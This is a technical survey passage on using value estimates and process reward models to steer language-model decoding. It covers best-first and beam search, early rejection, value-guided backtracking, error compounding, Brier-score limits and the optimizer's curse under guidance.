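A fixed threshold can fail even with perfect estimates. A prompt with a value of 0.4 starts below a threshold of 0.5, so the software would abandon every response before the first word, even though 40% of them would pass. Keeping a fixed share of the candidates avoids this. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) keeps the highest-scoring 75% of partial solutions at each stage, so some remain even when all the scores are low.

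Sun and colleagues found that their scorer was less accurate for early steps than for late ones, which they call "early-step bias". The name is a little misleading, because early forecasts can be less accurate without being too high or too low on average. To remedy it, they simulate further steps and move the current score part of the way towards the later one. If the scores are 0.45 now and 0.55 one step later, moving halfway gives 0.50. This helps if early scores are too low on average. If the estimates are already consistent, they don't change on average from one step to the next, so looking ahead adds information about one possible continuation but corrects no bias.

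### Search that can go back

Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix, whatever its length, so it depends on comparing scores across lead times. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this method on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They generated solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and guided the search with the same Qwen scorer that Park and colleagues tested.

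| Method | Accuracy | Reached an answer | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight complete solutions | 72.7% | 98.2% | 82 million |
| Beam search | 71.8% | 98.7% | 202 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 52.7% | 652 million |
| Best-first search, adjusted for depth | 48.1% | 57.1% | 680 million |

Most of best-first search's failures were problems it didn't finish. Assuming unanswered problems were scored as wrong, about 87% of the answers it reached were right, compared with about 73% for beam search. It probably finished the easier problems more often, which would inflate the 87% figure.

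Early scores that are too high would produce this pattern. In Park and colleagues' tests, this scorer gave bare questions near-perfect scores, which have almost no room to rise, so each new step tends to make the current path look worse than the shorter ones left behind. Cinquin and colleagues don't test this explanation and attribute the result to unreliable scores in general. Random errors could also send the search back repeatedly, because every extension adds more prefixes that might score higher by chance.

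Their depth adjustment doesn't settle the question, because they meant it to favour longer prefixes but the formula as printed would favour shorter ones. The formula multiplies each score by the maximum depth minus the current depth, a factor that shrinks as the prefix grows.

They also report that the correlation between the scores and final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. A perfect forecaster's correlation would also be lower ten steps earlier, because less of the outcome is settled by then, so this difference doesn't show a lead-time bias either.

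Limiting the search is one way to reduce the damage from comparisons across lead times. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of prefixes at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can no longer extend any shorter prefix, so it can't keep returning to the start. With Llama 3.1 8B and a trained process reward model, the method averaged 62.4% on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, compared with 56.9% for beam search and 56.1% for Monte Carlo tree search. It used about twice as many tokens as beam search but a third as many as Monte Carlo tree search. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

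Tree searches also average scores, so they can be affected by errors that wouldn't change a simple ranking. In some of Xu and colleagues' tests, a language model judges whether the reasoning so far is correct. The score is the probability of its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is no. If the model always gives the more likely answer, a 0.6 probability of "yes" becomes a score of 0.6, and a 0.4 probability becomes −0.6. This keeps individual prefixes in the same order but can change the order of branch averages. Suppose one branch contains prefixes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and another contains two with 0.6. The first branch has the higher average probability (0.65 against 0.6) but the lower average score (0.15 against 0.6).

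Averaging can also mix lead times. The average for a deeply explored branch comes mostly from late estimates, while the average for a neglected branch comes from one early estimate.

Monte Carlo tree search adds another complication, because it needs a starting score for continuations that it hasn't tried. In the version that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) use in *Don't throw away your value model!*, the search repeatedly picks the continuation with the highest

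$$Q + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where $Q$ is the continuation's estimated value, $p$ is its probability under the language model, $N$ and $n$ count the visits to the current prefix and to the continuation, and $c$ controls exploration. Adding a constant to every $Q$ would cancel, and multiplying every $Q$ would act like a change in $c$. But the standard method starts untried continuations at zero, so they don't share the error.

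Suppose $c$ is 1, two continuations each have a probability of 0.5, and the search has tried only one, which has an estimate of 10. After 16 visits, the untried continuation's total is 2, and the search would need about 400 visits before trying it. Liu and colleagues had estimates of this size and found that the search could become almost greedy, always following the first promising path. They fixed this by starting each new continuation at its parent's estimate, so that a shared offset cancels again.

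With this change, the search produced the requested sentiment more often than ordinary sampling from the same model, by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text. The estimates came from a PPO critic. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, this kind of network ranked mathematical steps little better than chance, but sentiment may be easier to judge from unfinished text.

Training can also produce a scorer whose scores are not comparable across lead times. *MedCoast* (2026), a method for biomedical questions, trains its critic on pairs of prefixes that share a parent. If the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, adding the same constant to the scores of all of one parent's children does not change the loss. The critic could then choose well between siblings even though its scores at different depths had no common scale.

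Log-probabilities have a common scale, but their totals favour short prefixes because each extra step lowers the total. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for mathematical search, divides the total by depth raised to a power α. If every step has a log-probability of −1, prefixes of 4 and 16 steps score −4 and −16 without this correction. They tie at α = 1, and the longer prefix scores higher when α is above 1. Developers choose α to shape the search, and the correction doesn't make the score a forecast of success.

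Deciding when to backtrack is difficult even without a full tree. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that an earlier method needed several ad hoc settings to decide when and how often to do so.

### Rejecting candidates early

Dropping a prefix is riskier than giving it a low probability. Hariri and colleagues observe that once a search has dropped every prefix that leads to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. They consider dropping a prefix safe only if a check proves that every completion of it will fail. Learned value estimates generally don't provide such proof, but a syllable count does when a line of verse that must have ten syllables already has eleven.

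In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) risk dropping good candidates in order to reduce computation. At each reasoning step, the base model writes only the first τ tokens of each of $N$ candidates, and a process reward model scores these fragments. The base model then completes the best-scoring quarter and the rest are dropped. Each completed candidate branches into four new ones.

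Because the fragments have the same length, an error that depends only on length cancels when they are compared. Their lead times can still differ, since 32 tokens might be most of one step and a small part of another. In Cheshmi and colleagues' simplified model, a score is the sum of independent contributions from each token, and the correlation between the partial score after $\tau$ tokens and the final score of an $L$-token step is $\sqrt{\tau/L}$. After 32 tokens, the correlation is 0.8 for a 50-token step and 0.4 for a 200-token step. They measured correlations above 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64.

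They also derive a limit on the probability of dropping the best candidate:

$$P(\text{best candidate dropped}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any other candidate's, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The derivation assumes that the noise is independent between candidates, that large errors are rare, and that the expected partial scores are in the same order as the expected final scores. The last assumption excludes errors that reverse the order, which are the errors that matter most.

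The bound is also weak unless the gap is large relative to the noise. With four candidates and a gap of twice the noise, it equals 1.1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. With 64 candidates, the bound guarantees a risk below 5% only if the gap is more than five times the noise. If 64 scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, neighbouring scores would be 0.016 apart, so the noise would have to be below 0.003. The real risk may be much lower than the bound, because the best candidate survives if it stays in the top quarter.

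"Best" in this formula means the candidate with the highest process reward score at the end of the step, which is not necessarily the one most likely to reach the right answer. If the scorer ranks completed steps wrongly, early rejection can keep the highest-scoring candidate every time and still drop the better solution.

Cheshmi and colleagues report 1.4 to 9 times less computation with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 1.5 to 4 times less with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They say performance doesn't drop, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows accuracy on SAT mathematics questions with the larger reward model.

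| Base model | Candidates | Complete steps | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 43.1% | 42.1% | 42.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64 | 51.4% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 56.8% |

Llama lost accuracy in every case shown, and the largest losses came with four candidates, where only one is kept each round. Early rejection can still be worthwhile for Llama if the saved computation is used to generate more candidates. With eight candidates and 128-token fragments, it scored 38.3% and used about a third less computation than four candidates with complete steps, which scored 37.1%. With the smaller reward model and four candidates, Llama's accuracy fell from 40.4% to 38.5% with 64-token fragments and to 32.2% with 128-token fragments. These results are harder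 to explain, because longer fragments should make rejection safer.

Qwen usually gained accuracy, even though scores were based on less of each step. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that dropping weak candidates makes room for new ones, but the standard search also keeps a quarter of its candidates and branches from them. Step length is another possible explanation, which they don't test. Qwen tends to write long, exploratory solutions, and if longer steps get higher scores regardless of quality, scoring complete steps would favour the longest candidates. Cutting every candidate at the same number of tokens would remove that advantage.

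## Do small errors add up over a long response?

The choice between A and B was a single decision, but a decoder that works token by token may make hundreds in one response. If the estimate behind each decision is slightly off, the finished text can be far from what perfect estimates would have produced. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, by Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, shows when this happens and proposes a decoder that can undo its earlier choices.

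The paper first defines what the decoder should produce. The target distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi(y)\,r(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the base model's probability of the complete response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, the target is the base model's passing responses in their original proportions, which the proportional rule produces when every estimate is exact. With graded rewards, $e^{r/\beta}$ usually replaces $r$.

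The paper then limits the error of each estimate by a ratio:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{\hat V(\text{prefix})}{V(\text{prefix})} \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.1, the estimate must lie between 0.364 and 0.44 for a value of 0.4, and between 0.00091 and 0.0011 for a value of 0.001. A prefix that can't succeed must have an estimate of exactly 0.

### A 10% error, repeated

Suppose the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response passes if it contains no c. The target is then a string of a's and b's, with each letter having probability 0.5 at each position. The estimator overstates the value by 10% when the latest letter is an a and is exact otherwise.

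At each step, the proportional rule gives a, b and c weights of 1.1, 1 and 0, so it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. A single choice is almost indistinguishable from a fair one between a and b, but the expected excess of a's grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the normal variation in the number of a's grows only with the square root of the length.

| Letters | Expected excess of a's | Excess in standard deviations | Distance from target |
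|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 95 | 3.0 | 0.87 |

The last column gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this example the distance grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it levels off near its maximum.

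Errors in the probabilities of individual responses grow faster. At least half of the target's probability belongs to responses with no more a's than b's. At 400 letters, the decoder produces each of these at most 0.64 times as often as it should. At 4,000 letters, this upper bound is 0.011, and it shrinks exponentially with length.

The errors distort the mix of responses, but every response in this example still passes, so an accuracy test would not detect them. Accuracy would fall if the estimator also gave nonzero estimates to prefixes that cannot lead to a passing response, which the error limit forbids. If a prefix containing c got 1% of the estimate for a clean one, and a and b were otherwise equal, the decoder would write c in only 0.5% of steps, but 14% of 400-letter responses would pass.

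A decoder that always kept the highest of the three estimates would write nothing but a's, however small ε was.

Such rules can also fail to find high rewards, even with perfect estimates. In another of the paper's examples, responses are 20 binary digits long. Those that start with 1 always earn about 0.002, while those that start with 0 earn either 1 or nothing and average about 0.001. Beam search with up to 512 beams discards every prefix that starts with 0, so it earns only about 0.002. Sampling from the target earns at least a third on average, because the target weights the rare responses that earn 1 in proportion to their reward.

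### An estimate that comes one step late

An estimator can also be useless for guidance even when it uses nearly all the information about the response. Suppose the base model writes 0s and 1s with equal probability and the reward is the share of 1s. Rohatgi and colleagues set β so that the target writes a 1 with probability 0.73. The estimator assigns each prefix the correct value for that prefix without its last digit.

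The estimate ignores the new digit, so adding a 0 and adding a 1 get the same value. The decoder therefore reproduces the base model, and its average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73.

Most of the tests described so far would miss this fault. After 200 digits, the estimate reflects 199 of them, so its resolution is almost perfect. As a forecast of $e^{r/\beta}$, it is also reliable at every lead time. It even passes the Bellman calibration test, which pools all prefixes that have the same estimate.

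The stricter consistency test, which is applied to one prefix at a time, does detect the fault. Whatever the model writes next, the next estimate will be 46% higher than the current one if the latest digit is a 1, and 46% lower if it is a 0.

### Why consistent estimates don't build up errors

Consistency matters so much here because of how the decoder turns estimates into probabilities. At each step it divides a candidate's weight by the total weight of all the candidates, which is the average next estimate. Write $\hat V_t$ for the estimate after $t$ steps and $M_t$ for the average next estimate from that prefix. Multiplying the probabilities of all $H$ steps gives

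$$P(y) = \pi(y)\,\frac{\hat V_H}{\hat V_0}\,\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\hat V_t}{M_t}.$$

If the estimates are consistent, $\hat V_t = M_t$ at every prefix and the product is 1. The intermediate estimates then have no effect on the result, and only errors in the scores of finished responses remain. If those scores are the true rewards, the decoder samples from the target exactly.

If the estimates are inconsistent, every gap between $\hat V_t$ and $M_t$ enters the product. In the letter example, each letter before the last contributes a factor of 1.1/1.05 if it is an a and 1/1.05 if it is a b. Gaps that depend only on lead time still cancel among responses of equal length, but gaps that favour some responses over others can compound into a large error. If one response gains 0.1% on another at each step, it will be 1.5 times too likely relative to the other after 400 steps and 55 times too likely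 after 4,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper limit for each case. With κ = 1 + ε, and ignoring small sampling errors, the distance from the target is at most $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ for consistent estimates and $H\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ otherwise. At ε = 0.1 and H = 400 steps, these limits are 0.44 and 175. The second is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. The first is looser than necessary, since a direct calculation shows that consistent estimates with this error can't move the distribution by more than 0.048 at any length.

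Some estimators are consistent by construction, such as Yuan and colleagues' ratio of a trained model's probabilities to a reference model's. Guiding the reference model with that ratio reproduces the trained model, so errors can't build up beyond those the trained model already has. The paper suggests this may explain why such implicit estimates seem to guide individual tokens better than separately trained value networks, although the implicit estimates may be harder to learn. Mudgal and colleagues' bootstrapping also encourages consistency but achieves it only approximately.

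### A decoder that can delete

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy for estimates that aren't consistent. Their method, value-guided backtracking, moves at random through the tree of possible prefixes. At each step it either adds a token or deletes the latest one, with these weights:

$$\text{delete: } \hat V(\text{prefix}), \qquad \text{add } z\text{: } \pi(z \mid \text{prefix})\,\hat V(\text{prefix}+z).$$

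Suppose a prefix has an estimate of 0.5, and its two equally likely continuations have estimates of 0.6 and 0.4. The weights are 0.5 for deleting, 0.3 for adding the better continuation and 0.2 for adding the worse one. Consistent estimates always make deletion and addition equally likely. If the continuations instead had estimates of 0.1 each, the total weight for addition would be 0.1, and the decoder would delete with probability 0.83. The decoder is more likely to delete when the estimates fall because the fall is evidence that the current prefix was overrated.

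The method handles the late estimator by deleting 0s more often than 1s. After it writes a 0, the next estimates are lower than the current one, so it deletes the 0 with probability 0.65, compared with 0.41 for a 1.

Under this rule, the walk also visits finished responses in proportion to their target probabilities in the long run, however bad the intermediate estimates are, provided that the decoder uses the true reward for finished responses. Each link between a prefix and its one-token extension has a weight equal to the extension's probability under the base model times its estimate. The walk crosses each link equally often in both directions, and it spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, whose weight $\pi(y)r(y)$ is proportional to the response's target probability.

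Bad estimates slow the walk, which needs on the order of $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps to get close to the target, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 400 tokens and ε = 0.1, that is over 200,000 steps before counting constants, compared with 400 for ordinary guided decoding. The walk may also stop at an unfinished prefix. The proof guarantees only a chance of $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$ of stopping at a finished response, so the software may have to restart the walk many times. A variant that waits longer at finished responses keeps the total number of steps near $H^2$.

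Those numbers are still far better than the ones for sampling without guidance when success is rare. In the letter example, the base model would need about $10^{70}$ attempts to write one passing response of 400 letters. They are less attractive for ordinary problems, where a few dozen unguided attempts may be enough. Longer steps help. If each sentence is one step, a response of 20 sentences has an $H^2$ of only 400.

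The dependence on ε could make the walk slow with current process reward models. Park and colleagues' results for R1 Qwen 7B on AIME imply that the average score of a bare question was at least five times the average pass rate. If ε were that large, the factor $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ would exceed 600. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and an overestimate shared by all unfinished prefixes would probably slow the walk much less.

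Lead-time errors affect this method, but not comparisons between candidates of equal length, because it compares a prefix with its own extensions. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 0.5B had to write 32 tokens without using the letter "e". The estimator was $\alpha$ raised to the number of tokens still to be written, or 0 if an "e" had already appeared. The value of $\alpha$ has no effect on ordinary guided decoding, since it cancels between candidates. But if 80% of next tokens avoid the letter, the walk deletes 11% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 38% at $\alpha = 0.5$. Across the values of $\alpha$ tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini judged the walk's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary guided decoding.

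### What the experiments found

The version Rohatgi and colleagues tested stops at the first finished response it reaches. This saves a lot of time, but the proof no longer applies and the results may be biased.

Their most detailed test used strings of brackets that must close in the right order. They trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then gave it a prompt of 16 round brackets, which it seldom completed correctly. They generated 3,000 completions with each method, using a trained value network and no access to the true reward.

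| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Proportional rule | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of eight at each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Backtracking | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| Backtracking with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Best-of-eight is better than plain backtracking for getting one correct answer, since it is more accurate and takes about a third as many steps. Plain backtracking is better for getting many different correct answers. The momentum version of backtracking, which reverses direction less often, does nearly as well for both purposes and uses much less computation.

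A second bracket test measured the mix of responses on 12 difficult openings and gave the decoders the true reward at the end. Backtracking matched the target's distribution of bracket positions better than the proportional rule on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. Momentum lost most of this advantage. But running the base model until it passed would have given the right distribution in an average of about 600 steps, compared with about 420 for backtracking. A saving of 30% is small for a method that still has some error. The completions were only 17 tokens long, though, and repeated sampling should take many more steps as responses get longer.

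Other tests suggest that backtracking helps most when mistakes show up late in the estimates. In one, responses consisted of blocks of four or five digits. The last digit of each block showed whether the earlier digits had an even or odd sum, and that sum had to be even in every block. The outcome was therefore settled one digit before the end of the block, but the networks learned to identify it there much more slowly than at the last digit. A decoder that guessed at that point would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting eight blocks right. Backtracking found passing responses faster in running time, and its advantage grew with response length.

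The estimator also needs information about earlier mistakes. When Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote Python test cases, backtracking was more accurate than the proportional rule if the value network received an average of the model's internal states over the whole response. The advantage disappeared if the network received only the latest state, which may mainly reflect recent tokens.

### Extensions in 2026

If token 5 of 400 is wrong, a walk that can delete only from the end has to remove 395 others to reach it. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) adapt the method to models that fill in tokens in any order, so it can erase a token anywhere. They prove that the number of steps still grows with the square of the length under the same kind of error limit. When repairing bracket strings, their version reached near-perfect accuracy in far fewer moves than the original.

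Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend the approach to models that generate images and robot plans by gradually removing noise. Adding noise back replaces deletion. Errors in the intermediate estimates again affect the speed but not the long-run target. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) places the original walk in a wider family of algorithms that can return to earlier states.

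All these guarantees about the target depend on the final reward being right. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), which combines guided sampling with a vote among the answers, gives an example where the reward was wrong. On a question about the guide words in a dictionary, a plain vote among the base model's answers was correct. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions that confused guide words with words of related meaning, and guided sampling moved towards their wrong answer. More backtracking can't correct this kind of error.

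### Why a low Brier score is not enough

These proofs limit relative error, but a Brier score measures squared differences. Suppose one prefix has a value of 0.02 and an estimate of 0.002, and another has a value of 0.618 and an estimate of 0.600. Each error adds about 0.0003 to the expected Brier score. But under the proportional rule, the first prefix gets a tenth of its proper weight and the second gets 97%.

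In an extreme example from Rohatgi and colleagues, only one string of 40 binary digits passes, and the estimator outputs 0 for the first 20 digits and the exact value afterwards. None of its estimates is off by more than one in a million, so its Brier score is almost perfect. Yet the decoder has to guess the first 20 digits, which have about a million possible combinations. A skill score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because even a perfect estimator would score only about one in a million after 20 digits.

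Their main theorem on this point concerns squared error in the exponential value, which gives high rewards extra weight. In the proof, the base model almost always starts with a 1. Half of the target's responses start with a 0, and nearly all of those then follow one hidden string of digits. After a 0, the estimator gives every prefix the score that belongs to the hidden string, so the scores contain no information about what the string is. Its mean squared error is still low on text from both the base model and the target, because the base model rarely starts with a 0 and the target rarely leaves the hidden string after a 0.

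So no decoder that relies on those scores can find the string efficiently, however much it backtracks, unless it can also check the final reward. With 40 digits, at least a quarter of the target's probability can fall on responses that the decoder produces more than 100 billion times less often than it should.

A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show that an estimator is safe to use for long guided generation. The paper's weaker error condition suggests also measuring the averages of $\hat V/V$ and $V/\hat V$ over prefixes of responses drawn from the target. Both averages must be at most 1 + ε for each prompt and lead time. With pass-or-fail rewards, the prefixes come from the base model's passing responses.

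The average of $\hat V/V$ is easy to measure. A prefix appears among passing responses in proportion to its base-model probability times its value, so the values cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{passing}}\!\left[\frac{\hat V}{V}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\hat V]}{V(\text{prompt})}.$$

This is the average estimate at that lead time divided by the prompt's pass rate, so it is an ordinary check for overestimation. The average of $V/\hat V$ requires fresh rollouts from prefixes of passing responses, and each prefix's pass rate in those rollouts is divided by its estimate. It detects good prefixes whose estimates are close to zero. An estimate of 0.002 for a value of 0.02 contributes 10 to this average, while a correct estimate contributes 1.

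Under this condition, Rohatgi and colleagues still guarantee that backtracking gives most of the target's responses a reasonable share of their proper probability, even without the true reward. The guarantee is much weaker, and the number of steps grows with the fifth power of the response's length. They also show that raising the estimates can help meet the condition. If no estimate is off by more than 10% of the prompt's pass rate, adding that amount to every estimate (0.02 for a pass rate of 0.2) ensures that none is too low, and the condition then holds with ε = 0.2. The developer needs a rough estimate of the pass rate, which requires generating some complete responses to the prompt.

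## Do the forecasts stay valid once they steer generation?

Most of the tests so far compare estimates with what the base model does without guidance. A decoder that acts on the estimates disturbs this comparison because it picks prefixes for their high estimates, changes the text that follows them, and leaves the rejected prefixes unfinished. An estimator that was perfectly reliable on unguided text can then look too optimistic or too pessimistic.

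### The winner's estimate is too high

Suppose a decoder compares eight candidates that are each worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one averages 0.64, even though the candidate it belongs to is worth 0.5. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their figures for options of equal value, where the overestimate averages 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.43 with eight.

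Ben-Haim's proof that the effect is general takes one line. Let $i^*$ be the candidate with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one with the highest true value. Then

$$\hat V_{i^*} - V_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat V_{i^*} - V_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat V_{i'} - V_{i'}.$$

The first inequality holds because $V_{i'}$ is the highest value, and the second because $\hat V_{i^*}$ is the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages zero or more.

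Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate also biases estimates made from rollouts. If eight candidates are each worth 0.5 and each gets eight rollouts, the highest pass rate averages 0.75. Re-estimating the winner's value from fresh rollouts removes the bias, because their errors didn't affect the choice. Rerunning a trained value network doesn't help, because it gives the same estimate.

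The overestimate shrinks when the candidates differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper gives figures that imply an average overestimate of 0.054 for three candidates worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with the same errors as before. The figure first published, which Ben-Haim's notes still use, would have implied 0.022. Correlated errors also reduce the overestimate. Candidates that continue the same prefix share most of their text, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two errors, the overestimate for eight equally good candidates falls by half, to 0.07.

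The winner can still be a good choice even when its estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, explains that taking the best-looking option at each node of a decision tree can be sensible, but averaging those options' estimates overstates the tree's value. In decoding, the inflated estimate causes harm when the software uses it for something other than choosing the winner, such as deciding whether to stop searching or comparing the best of eight candidates with a prefix that had no competitors.

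The inflation can also build up along a path. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that when someone picks the best of several random paths, the total inflation is the sum of one premium per step. If a scorer adds up step scores with independent errors of 0.1, the best of eight equally good solutions is overrated on average by 0.14 after one step and 0.71 after 25.

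### Unbiased estimates and reliable estimates

The curse is easier to understand if we distinguish unbiased estimates from reliable ones. An estimate is unbiased if $\mathbb{E}[\hat V \mid V] = V$, so prefixes worth 0.7 get estimates that average 0.7. It is reliable if $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \hat V] = \hat V$, so prefixes with an estimate of 0.7 are worth 0.7 on average. Reliability diagrams test only reliability.

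Suppose true values are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each estimate adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and the same standard deviation. These estimates are unbiased, but prefixes with an estimate of 0.7 are worth only 0.6 on average, because high estimates tend to have positive errors. Moving every estimate halfway to 0.5 makes the estimates reliable but biased, since a prefix worth 0.7 then gets an estimate of 0.6 on average.

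No imperfect estimator can be both unbiased and reliable. Unbiasedness implies $\mathbb{E}[V\hat V] = \mathbb{E}[V^2]$, and reliability implies $\mathbb{E}[V\hat V] = \mathbb{E}[\hat V^2]$. If both hold, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat V - V)^2] = 0$, so the estimates have no error.

Reliable estimates already allow for luck, but this removes the curse only if the candidates' values are independent. With the estimates that move halfway to 0.5, if each of eight candidates has its own independent value, the winner's estimate and true value both average 0.60. If all eight candidates for a prompt share one value, which varies from prompt to prompt, the winner's estimate averages 0.57 but its true value averages 0.50. The reliability diagram is perfect in both cases. Real candidates are probably closer to the second case, since they seldom differ much in value.

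The condition that removes the effect is reliability given all the candidates' estimates:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_i \mid \hat V_1, \dots, \hat V_K] = \hat V_i.$$

Smith and Winkler's remedy replaces each raw estimate with the expected true value given all the estimates. The decoder chooses using only the estimates, so learning which candidate it chose adds no information, and that candidate is worth its revised estimate on average. The remedy requires a probability distribution for the true values and another for the errors. Ben-Haim objects that these distributions may be unknown. The objection is weaker for language models, because we can use rollouts to measure how values vary within and between prompts.

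### When guidance changes what comes next

Guidance can make a correct forecast look pessimistic. For example, a base model might be equally likely to write either of two next steps, one leading to a passing response 60% of the time and the other 40%. The correct forecast for the base model before that step is 50%, but if the decoder always picks the better step, 60% of responses pass.

The gap between the unguided value and the guided pass rate grows with the number of guided choices left. Suppose each sentence is right 95% of the time and any error makes the whole output fail. A decoder that draws two candidates for each sentence, and can recognise a correct one, makes an error in only 0.25% of sentences. With two sentences left, the unguided value is 0.90 and the guided pass rate is 0.995. With ten left, they are 0.60 and 0.975. A researcher who compared these forecasts with guided results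 would therefore find an error that increases with lead time, even though the forecasts are correct for unguided generation.

This apparent pessimism can hide the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency of the highest of several estimates to be too high. If the top-scoring candidate of eight has an estimate of 0.64 but a value of 0.5 without further guidance, and later guidance raises its pass rate to 0.64, the estimate will seem accurate.

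Doctors face the same problem when a forecast of a patient's outcome prompts treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simple setting that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors act on it, it was useless for their decisions. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A similar argument applies to estimates made at the prompt. The prompts are the same with and without guidance, so if the estimates are reliable in both conditions, the average pass rates must be equal and guidance brought no overall improvement. The argument doesn't apply to later prefixes, because guidance may already have steered the response to a better prefix.

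Forecasts can look accurate after deployment even when acting on them causes harm. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help. They die sooner, and the model separates long from short survival better than before. A language-model system could create the same problem by giving low-scoring prefixes only a few hundred more tokens. Many would fail because they reached the token limit before finishing, which would make the low scores look accurate.

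Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect outcomes, but that these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an estimate of 0.5 gives a prefix one attempt, which passes half the time, and an estimate of 1 gives it enough attempts to guarantee a pass. Assigning every prefix 0.5 and assigning every prefix 1 are then both perfectly reliable, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0 respectively. Reliability on guided text therefore can't show which policy is better.

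One approach is to retrain the estimator on guided text. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, argue that estimators trained only on the base model's responses misjudge the better prefixes that guidance produces. They train an estimator on four base-model responses per prompt, use it to guide a second batch of responses, and then train again. They report higher rewards than earlier guided-decoding methods on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following. In 77.5% of dialogue comparisons, GPT-4 rated the guided response above the base model's.

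Retraining in this way exposes the estimator to unfamiliar prefixes and changes its forecast from unguided to guided reward. The second estimator learns from text that the first one guided, but once the second guides generation, the text changes again, and so does the reward it has to forecast. Perdomo calls a predictor *performatively stable* if no alternative would score better on the outcomes that the predictor itself brings about. Two rounds of training may not reach that point.

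However, a decoder doesn't always need forecasts for guided generation. The proportional rule reaches its target with exact base-model values, even though those values no longer predict how often guided responses pass.

### Rejected prefixes leave no outcomes

A decoder that keeps one candidate in eight never finishes the other seven, so nobody learns whether their low estimates were right. If the decoder rejects every prefix with an estimate below 0.5, the lower half of the reliability diagram is empty. The upper half may still be valid, because the decoder selected those prefixes by their estimates alone.

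Earlier estimates are harder to test because whether the software keeps a response depends on how it develops afterwards. Suppose 1,000 prefixes have a correct estimate of 0.5. By halfway, the estimate has risen to 0.8 for 500 responses and fallen to 0.2 for the other 500, which the software drops. The base model finishes the remaining 500 unguided, and 400 pass. The early estimate should be compared with the pass rate if all 1,000 had been finished unguided, which is 0.5. The observed rate is 0.8 among finished responses, or 0.4 if dropped responses count as failures.

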